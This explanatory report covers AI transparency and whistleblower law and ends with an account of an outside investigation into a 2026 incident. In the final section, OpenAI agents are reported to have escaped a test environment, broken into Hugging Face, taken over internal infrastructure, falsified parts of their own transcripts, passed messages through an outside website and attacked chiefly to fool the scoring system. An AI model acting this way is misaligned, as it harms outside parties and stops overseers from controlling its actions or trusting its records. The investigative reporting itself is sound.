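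xAI replied that the state really wanted to influence its models' political views by exposing supposedly biased data. It cited a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Judge Bernal pointed out that this came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself restricted what data a company could use or what its models could produce.

Judge Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. He was inclined to think AB 2013 would pass this test. But the Supreme Court has mostly used it for misleading advertising, so he chose the stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the state to show that a law directly advances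 a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

Judge Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But evidence at trial might show that the summaries help consumers very little, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He therefore found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

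He also rejected the vagueness argument for now. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", but its lawyers had used the word throughout their complaint without difficulty. The list of twelve topics gave companies reasonable guidance even though it was not exhaustive. He left some uncertainties for later, including whether the law treats data for "training" differently from data for "development".

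The reasoning on free speech may make safety laws harder to defend. California defended AB 2013 as help for consumers, and judges give the state more freedom to regulate information for customers. But a dangerous AI model might harm people who are not its customers. A state that wants developers to publish safety evidence for everyone's benefit may need a different justification, or may have to persuade judges that customers need the same evidence.

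### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July 2026 California answered that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

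Several groups filed briefs supporting California that month. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and organisations compared the summary to an ingredient label. They said parents, artists and financial advisers all have reasons to want the summary, and that the law does not require developers to disclose datasets or source code. They asked the court to apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test. The label comparison works better for free speech than for takings, since the First Circuit protected tobacco companies from having to publish their ingredients. However, Hattingh notes that California already requires some form of disclosure about the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, among other goods.

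An appeals court ruling would matter well beyond xAI because it would bind federal trial courts across the western states, where many AI companies have their headquarters. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, predicted a decision in the second half of 2026.

### A safety test that competitors could copy

AB 2013 requires only a summary. A state might instead require developers to publish their methods for testing models in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer that Hattingh imagined, whose efficient safety test rivals could easily copy, would then have a strong reason to sue. That test might measure, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

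The developer would have to describe its method to the court more precisely than xAI described its datasets, and show that it had kept the method secret and gained from doing so. It could probably do this, since a more efficient test saves staff time and computing power.

The developer might then argue that publication would destroy the secret's entire value. One of the judges in the tobacco case accepted a similar argument. Hattingh, however, knows of no company that has won a trade secret case by claiming an outright taking, and he points out that publication destroys a secret rather than handing it to the government. The developer could also keep using the test, though it would lose its advantage over rivals.

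Under the *Penn Central* test, the size of the loss would depend on what the court compared it with. The method might be worth a great deal on its own but very little compared with the developer's whole business. Judges have some freedom to choose the comparison.

The developer's expectations would matter most, as they did for Monsanto. If the developer had invented the test while the law let it keep such methods secret, it could claim that the state had changed the rules after the developer had spent the money. Its claim would be much weaker if the state had already announced that it would publish testing methods. A law that applies to past models, as AB 2013 does, is harder to defend because a company cannot undo its release of a model in 2022.

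Hattingh worries that states are creating the wrong expectations by passing AI safety laws, including California's, that let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. He argues that a developer could later cite those exemptions as proof that it had always expected secrecy, much as the tobacco companies relied on tradition. He would allow no trade secret exemption where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk. States that have already granted broad exemptions could still change them, but this would be easier to defend for future work than for past work.

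The state's best argument would be based on the purpose of its law, because governments have more freedom to interfere with property when they are protecting public health or responding to an emergency. Musser thinks courts might extend this freedom to safety tests for the most powerful models. The developer would reply that a regulator could read the method in private. That is a good reply for a bioweapons test, because publishing detailed questions and answers about weapons could help people who want to build them. The state would have a stronger case if it published the results and a general description of the test, kept the full method confidential, and offered compensation to any developer that could prove a loss.

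### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

AI companies depend on trade secrets more than many other businesses. Musser explains that copyright probably does not cover model weights, because copyright requires a human author and a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, which can include a new algorithm or a description of a model's architecture. Much progress in AI also comes from many small improvements in data and technique that are hard to describe in a patent application. If a company has to publish these improvements, it may have no legal way to stop rivals from using them.

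xAI adds that without such protection companies would invest less in new products. It also says that consumers care more about how well a model performs than about what data its developer used. Only competitors, on this view, have the skill and motivation to make full use of the summaries.

Disclosure can also help attackers. According to Musser, even high-level information about how a company collects data can help someone plant misleading material online for the company to train on. Competitors can already train a cheaper model on another model's answers, so companies have reason to guard the information that is still secret. A foreign intelligence service can read whatever a company posts on a public website without having to steal it. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the pesticide law by barring the EPA from giving companies' studies to foreign or multinational pesticide producers.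 That works when people have to request documents from an agency, but not when a company must post them online.

Secrecy laws do not stop all knowledge from moving between rivals. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed, for the second time, a lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to steal secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she ruled that asking new recruits about their past work did not amount to encouraging theft. If companies can learn about each other's methods by hiring people, a general summary of training data is unlikely to be what lets a rival catch up.

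Supporters of disclosure say that users need to know the dates of the training data to judge where a model may be out of date. They say researchers need to know what the data contains to check whether a developer trained a model on the questions used to test it, which would make its test scores misleading. Hattingh also argues that some risks become visible only after publication, as when scientists learn that an ingredient in an existing product is toxic.

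The advocacy group CAIDP thinks that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best protection against people using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done this without information about the data. AB 2013 might help a little, because it requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned their data and why. But a general answer would not show how well the cleaning worked, so outsiders would still need to test the model or get access to the data.

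Information about data sources can show attackers where to plant false material and researchers where to look for it. Secrecy makes more sense for details that are much more useful to attackers, such as a company's exact filtering rules, than for basic facts that customers cannot find out for themselves, such as whether the company used personal data.

David Levine argues that companies can disclose useful information about an AI system without revealing its inner workings, which also supports publishing such basic facts. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) goes further. It argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about systems that increasingly shape what people read online, and that courts should therefore be lenient towards laws that make accurate information about commercial products public.

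Musser supports some disclosure but thinks legislators rely on it too much. In 2016 ProPublica reported that software for predicting reoffending was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white defendants as future offenders. Computer scientists then showed that no program could satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once if the underlying rates of reoffending differed between groups. Legislators turned to disclosure partly because it let them avoid choosing a definition. But learning that a company used biased data does not make its decisions fairer. A state could instead set a standard that a model must meet and leave the company's methods secret, although somebody would still have to check that the model met it.

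### How courts read trade secrets in private

A judge can consider a trade secret without making it public. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, courts must take reasonable steps to protect alleged secrets during a lawsuit. They can hold private hearings, seal records and order everyone involved not to disclose what they learn. Federal judges can also issue protective orders, which let the other side read confidential documents under strict conditions. An order may allow only outside lawyers and independent experts to see the most sensitive material, which keeps it from a competitor's own staff.

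AI companies have already accepted such arrangements. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright lawsuit by book authors, the parties agreed in September 2024 on rules that let the authors' lawyers and experts inspect OpenAI's training data on a secure computer with no internet connection. xAI cited an order from that case in arguing that its own dataset information was a trade secret. But the case also shows that a company's opponents in court can examine its training data without competitors seeing it.

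xAI could have asked to file a detailed description of its datasets under seal. Judge Bernal could then have compared the description with the twelve topics in AB 2013 and decided whether a summary would really reveal anything valuable. Companies sometimes say that they cannot prove a secret without destroying it, but sealed filings largely answer that objection.

Outsiders can obtain much less under the state secrets privilege, because even a strong need for the evidence cannot overcome a valid claim. A company has no such absolute right to withhold its trade secrets. The judge can weigh the other side's need for a trade secret against the harm of disclosure, and can order the company to hand it over. If the company refuses, the judge can decide the disputed point against it, as the trial judge did against the government in the B-29 crash case before the Supreme Court reversed him. The opposing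 lawyers need permission under the court's order to see the secret, but not a security clearance.

But protective orders depend on a lawsuit, which requires someone with a legal claim against the company and enough money to pursue it. A worried researcher or customer often has neither. The lawyers who read the documents may not describe them in public, and if the parties settle, the evidence may stay sealed. Journalists and other outsiders can ask a judge to unseal records that influenced a ruling, but the company can object by showing that they contain trade secrets.

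## OpenAI's exit agreements and employee reports

Employees of an AI company see its test results at work, without needing a judge's permission, but a contract usually stops them from passing the results on. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had gone much further, using money that employees had already earned to stop them from criticising the company after they left.

### The exit agreements

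OpenAI's exit agreement required former employees to keep its information confidential and not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That stake was probably worth millions of dollars, according to a Vox passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Employees had little time to decide whether to sign, and threats to take away vested equity are fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

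The non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, goes well beyond trade secret law. A former employee who has only promised confidentiality can still call the company reckless, as long as they reveal nothing secret. A non-disparagement clause forbids that criticism even if it rests on public facts. Because OpenAI's former employees could not mention the agreement, outsiders had no way to know that a contract might explain their silence.

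Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

After Vox published its article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Days later Vox obtained company documents containing the threat, signed by Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The signatures show that OpenAI's leaders had approved official documents containing the threat, but they do not prove that Altman lied, because executives sign many documents without reading every clause.

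OpenAI then told former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove those terms from its standard exit papers. It did not release anyone from the duty to keep its information confidential.

This took about a week and involved no court or regulator. Kokotajlo had little legal protection, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. OpenAI gave way because he was willing to lose the money and because journalists had obtained the documents.

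### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because these protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

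In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies for four commitments. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had earned. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. And they should not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising their concerns had failed.

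OpenAI had already met much of the first request when it dropped the non-disparagement terms. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because a single employee would decide that the other channels had failed, and nobody can make published information secret again. The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

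### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more other OpenAI employees filed an anonymous whistleblower complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates financial markets. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to the agency's chairman and asked him to investigate. The lawyers said that OpenAI's agreements barred employees from talking to the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The SEC pays these awards to people whose information leads to large penalties.

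The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses not to discuss its internal investigations without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had silenced.

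Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, received a copy of the lawyers' letter and gave it to the press. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected reports to regulators. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not find out whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

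The rule protects only reports about securities violations. An OpenAI employee could use it to report that the company had misled investors about its safety testing. It would not help an employee who believed that a model was dangerous but that the company had been honest with investors about the danger.

### Immunity under trade secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives broader protection. It amended section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code so that a person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The person can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and it applies even if their suspicion is mistaken.

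Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out cannot collect punitive damages or lawyers' fees if it later sues the employee for taking trade secrets. The law firm representing the OpenAI whistleblowers listed this provision among those that the company's agreements might have violated, according to Whistleblower Network News.

But the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or stop the company from dismissing the employee. Because it applies to trade secret law, the company might still sue for breach of contract. Above all, the immunity applies only if the employee suspects that someone has broken a law.

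### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in a frontier developer's San Francisco office prepares new models for safety testing. Test results suggest the next model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Her managers have read the results and plan to release the model because they think the company's filters will block such requests. She thinks the filters are too weak. The company has followed its published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results (its safety framework), and as far as she knows, no law forbids the release.

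An employee could complain to her managers, but they have already made the decision she objects to. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

If she sent the results to a federal official, the immunity would not protect her, because she does not suspect a violation. The company could sue her if the results revealed a trade secret, such as an unusual testing method. She could leave out the method and report only her conclusion, but that would probably still breach her confidentiality agreement. It would also make it harder for the official to judge whether she was right. She is unlikely to go to prison, because she is not handing the results to a rival.

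### What SB 53 gives her

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report a danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

Commentators disagree about whom California's AI whistleblower law covers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law-firm summary, tells employers to notify "all employees" of their rights. But the enacted text requires notice only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, and a theft of model weights that causes harm. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the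 group.

Other employees have some protection. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior, and SB 53 leaves that right in place. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks, so any employee can now report a suspected breach of either rule. But only covered employees can safely report a danger without suspecting a violation.

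The engineer therefore needs to know whether she is a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that most people whose work relates to safety probably are. The term could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. No clear answer is likely until a court decides, and by then she may have lost her job. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

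She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. Her concern about biological weapons fits this definition. A colleague's fear that a chatbot was encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves would not, because each death would be a separate incident.

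If she qualifies, she can report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Her employer cannot enforce a contract that prevents this. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists or the public, even in an emergency, so it would not have protected a public warning like Kokotajlo's. It also does not expressly forbid a company to pay departing staff not to criticise it in public, and its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees.

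SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer working on a model for the Pentagon's classified networks might therefore have less protection than one working on a consumer chatbot.

SB 53 is strongest on retaliation. If the company dismisses the engineer, she has to show only that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up, and can order the company to pay her legal fees.

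These rules matter because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Making the employer prove its reasons would help, but concerns like hers would probably fall outside SB 53 unless she had reported a violation of law.

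Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company. They must update the employee each month and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if only a few people can use the channel, managers may easily guess who wrote a report, and that the law does not expressly forbid them from trying to identify the author.

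The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each. A $10,000 fine would be negligible for a developer with $500 million in revenue, though damages in a lawsuit could cost it more.

The engineer's report might not achieve much even if the company did not retaliate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General can sue a developer for violating SB 53 but has no clear authority to act when nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General could send her report to the Governor, the Legislature or federal agencies, after considering the company's trade secrets, but none of them has clear power to delay the release.

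### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties, would protect more people. It would cover current and former employees and contractors across the AI industry, whether or not their jobs involve safety. They could report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

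The engineer would have a good case under this last category. She would not have to show that the danger could kill more than 50 people, though she might have to argue over whether relying on filters was a proper response. She could go to Congress, the Justice Department or her own manager, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and double her lost pay. But the bill would not require anyone to act on her report, and it would not protect her if she went to the press.

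The bill has made little progress. Twenty-two groups have urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

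Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House and the Senate in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill's Democratic sponsors could reintroduce it, but the new leaders have not yet decided which committees will handle AI.

### The European Union

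A colleague in the company's Paris office would be in a stronger position than the engineer. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, so releasing a model with weak filters might violate it even if the release is legal in California. The colleague would need only reasonable grounds to believe a breach had occurred. The directive also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly breaking them.

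The directive lets people report to their company or directly to the authorities, including the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. They can go public if the authorities do not act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A company cannot win a lawsuit against them for revealing a trade secret if they reasonably thought they had to reveal it to expose the breach. The directive also protects contractors, former employees and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work.

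The engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same information. But if she had a Californian contract and her employer dismissed her, she would probably struggle to rely on a European law in an American court.

### How intelligence staff report

American intelligence staff have had a legal way to report secret problems to Congress since the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. An employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious or flagrant problem or abuse, to an inspector general without having to allege a crime. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can approach the committees directly after following security procedures.

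This has not always worked as intended. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and the administration handed it over within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

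The 1998 law also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. That would have been an obstacle for Edward Snowden, because judges had approved the phone records programme and the intelligence committees already knew about it. He went to journalists, and the Justice Department charged him under the Espionage Act. Courts have not let defendants facing such charges argue in their defence that the public needed the information.

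An AI employee who speaks publicly takes a much smaller risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Such criticism is not a crime. If he had published internal documents to support it, he could have faced a ruinous lawsuit, but probably not prison.

But AI staff have less help than intelligence officers in getting a warning checked. An inspector general can compare an intelligence officer's complaint with the agency's secret files and report problems to Congress, but AI staff have no equivalent. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no right to inspect the model, and the office may not have staff who could judge the test results.

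### What companies can change themselves

OpenAI's retreat in 2024 shows how quickly a company can give up contractual rights. Any developer could accept the four requests in the "Right to Warn" letter without waiting for Congress. It could also close much of the gap in the federal immunity by adding a clause to its contracts that promises not to sue or dismiss employees who tell named officials or an agreed outside organisation about a severe danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The company could then hardly claim that such a disclosure was theft, because it had permitted it.

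A company can also publish its policy for handling employees' reports, as OpenAI has since done. Staff can then compare the policy with what happens to them, and outsiders can see whether reports go to the board or stop with the manager who caused the problem. Publishing the number of reports each year, and how many led to changes, would take little effort and reveal no trade secrets.

But a company can withdraw a voluntary policy, and it usually decides for itself whether it has kept its promises. It also cannot permit employees to disclose secrets that belong to its suppliers or customers. Only legislators can give employees immunity against every owner of a secret, require employers to justify dismissals in court, and impose the same rules on companies that would rather keep their staff quiet. Legislators would also have to create an office, or empower an existing one, to investigate reports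 of danger and act on them.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Governor and the Legislature a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, with names and trade secrets removed. The summaries will give some evidence of how the state's rules are working, but a low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because employees might have little to report or might not know whether the law covers them.

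## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident

California's Attorney General can receive an employee's warning about an AI model but has no right to inspect the model. Outside experts can inspect one if the developer allows it, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on a system it meant to keep off the internet, and it did not realise until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own models were probably responsible.

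OpenAI then agreed to an outside assessment by two nonprofits. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, joined them under a contract with METR. The three published their findings and the terms of the assessment in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

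### What OpenAI let them investigate

The two sides agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' remit did not include checking the first claim, and nearly all the records they read came from 7 July or later.

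The agreement listed seven questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI requested the last question. It is a fair question, because the test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be hacked in the way the test required. But the answer could also shift some blame from OpenAI to the test's creators.

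The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs. The agreement also left out three subjects that METR had recommended a day earlier for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour.

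As a result, outsiders could not examine OpenAI's own conduct. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents in the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal system. It made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before agents found another way onto the internet. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It deserves credit for publishing this, but the public has only the company's account of what the staff knew and why they let the test continue.

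Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the investigation had arguably missed the most important events. On 19 July, six days after the agreed period ended, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Shlegeris said this probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

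Other researchers soon found evidence of a wider pattern without OpenAI's help. In late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of stray agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents, which had begun using the site as a message board in May. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it. Fortune (2026) described further traces on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Because these traces were on other people's websites, OpenAI could not limit what investigators saw, as it could in its own offices.

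### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days at its San Francisco offices, the only place where they could study the agents' logs. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and left on 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

During the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and its written reasoning, and about 200 more when they asked. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators could not tell how much was missing. On their second visit, they took a random sample of 100 messages the agents had sent one another. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI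 repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then collected a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators estimated that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Cotra said the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have relied on a selection that missed most of the attack. OpenAI was generous to extend the investigation, which it had no obligation to do.

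METR listed the remaining gaps. The agents had sometimes communicated through other channels. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so the set captured a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board. The agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators noticed only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

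The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of the model too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR had called in July for outsiders to be able to run the models involved in an incident, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind.

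The three investigators could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, although other copies of it had joined the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Wijk called it "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, and Greenblatt jokingly described the project as a "slop-vestigation". The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

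METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for using the company's models and estimated that its team used about $400,000 worth. Because the credits paid for the analysis and not for METR's staff, they create a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would. But the investigators still depended on OpenAI to do their work. At their request, the company raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) per minute.

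### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. Citing its intellectual property, it also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report to the company. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Readers cannot check these against the original words, and the investigators were unsure what some of the originals meant.

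OpenAI's redactions also covered some figures and details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would tell readers what kind of material was missing. OpenAI commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators corrected mistakes and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can see many of the redactions but not these changes.

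According to a "redaction summary statement" on the first page, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" apart from the cuts noted in the text.

This assurance has some value because the people giving it had seen the uncut version. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the omission, they could have said so on the first page, which gave OpenAI a reason not to try. Nobody could give the public such an assurance in the B-29 case, because no judge had read the Air Force's accident report.

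However, the statement covers only information that the investigators received and OpenAI then cut, not records that OpenAI never gave them. It also applies only to information that was important to their conclusions, which answer seven questions. The statement could therefore be true even if OpenAI cut a detail about its safeguards that the public would very much want to know. Readers cannot see what was cut, so they have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

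METR had worked under tighter terms before. In an October 2025 post about its review of the safety tests for an OpenAI model, METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required the company to review and approve the post. When someone asked that year about the redactions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material removed, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. If every such report began with a list like this, readers could judge whether the missing material was likely to matter, and a list written in general terms would reveal very little.

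### The fear of not being invited back

In a footnote, the investigators admitted that their relationship with AI companies had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR needs good working relationships with developers, and the investigators were "consciously aware" that they might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They said they still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

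The investigators' worry was reasonable, because a company that regrets inviting an outside investigation probably won't invite another, and the public would then learn less about the next incident. But readers cannot tell which passages the investigators softened. Refusing payment does not remove the pressure to soften findings, since OpenAI could punish METR just as effectively by denying it access.

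The investigators reached at least one important conclusion that differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions to their test. The investigators, who had not seen OpenAI's report, concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring system worked so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents that are looking for something else. OpenAI let the finding stand, although it could probably have removed much of the evidence as non-public information.

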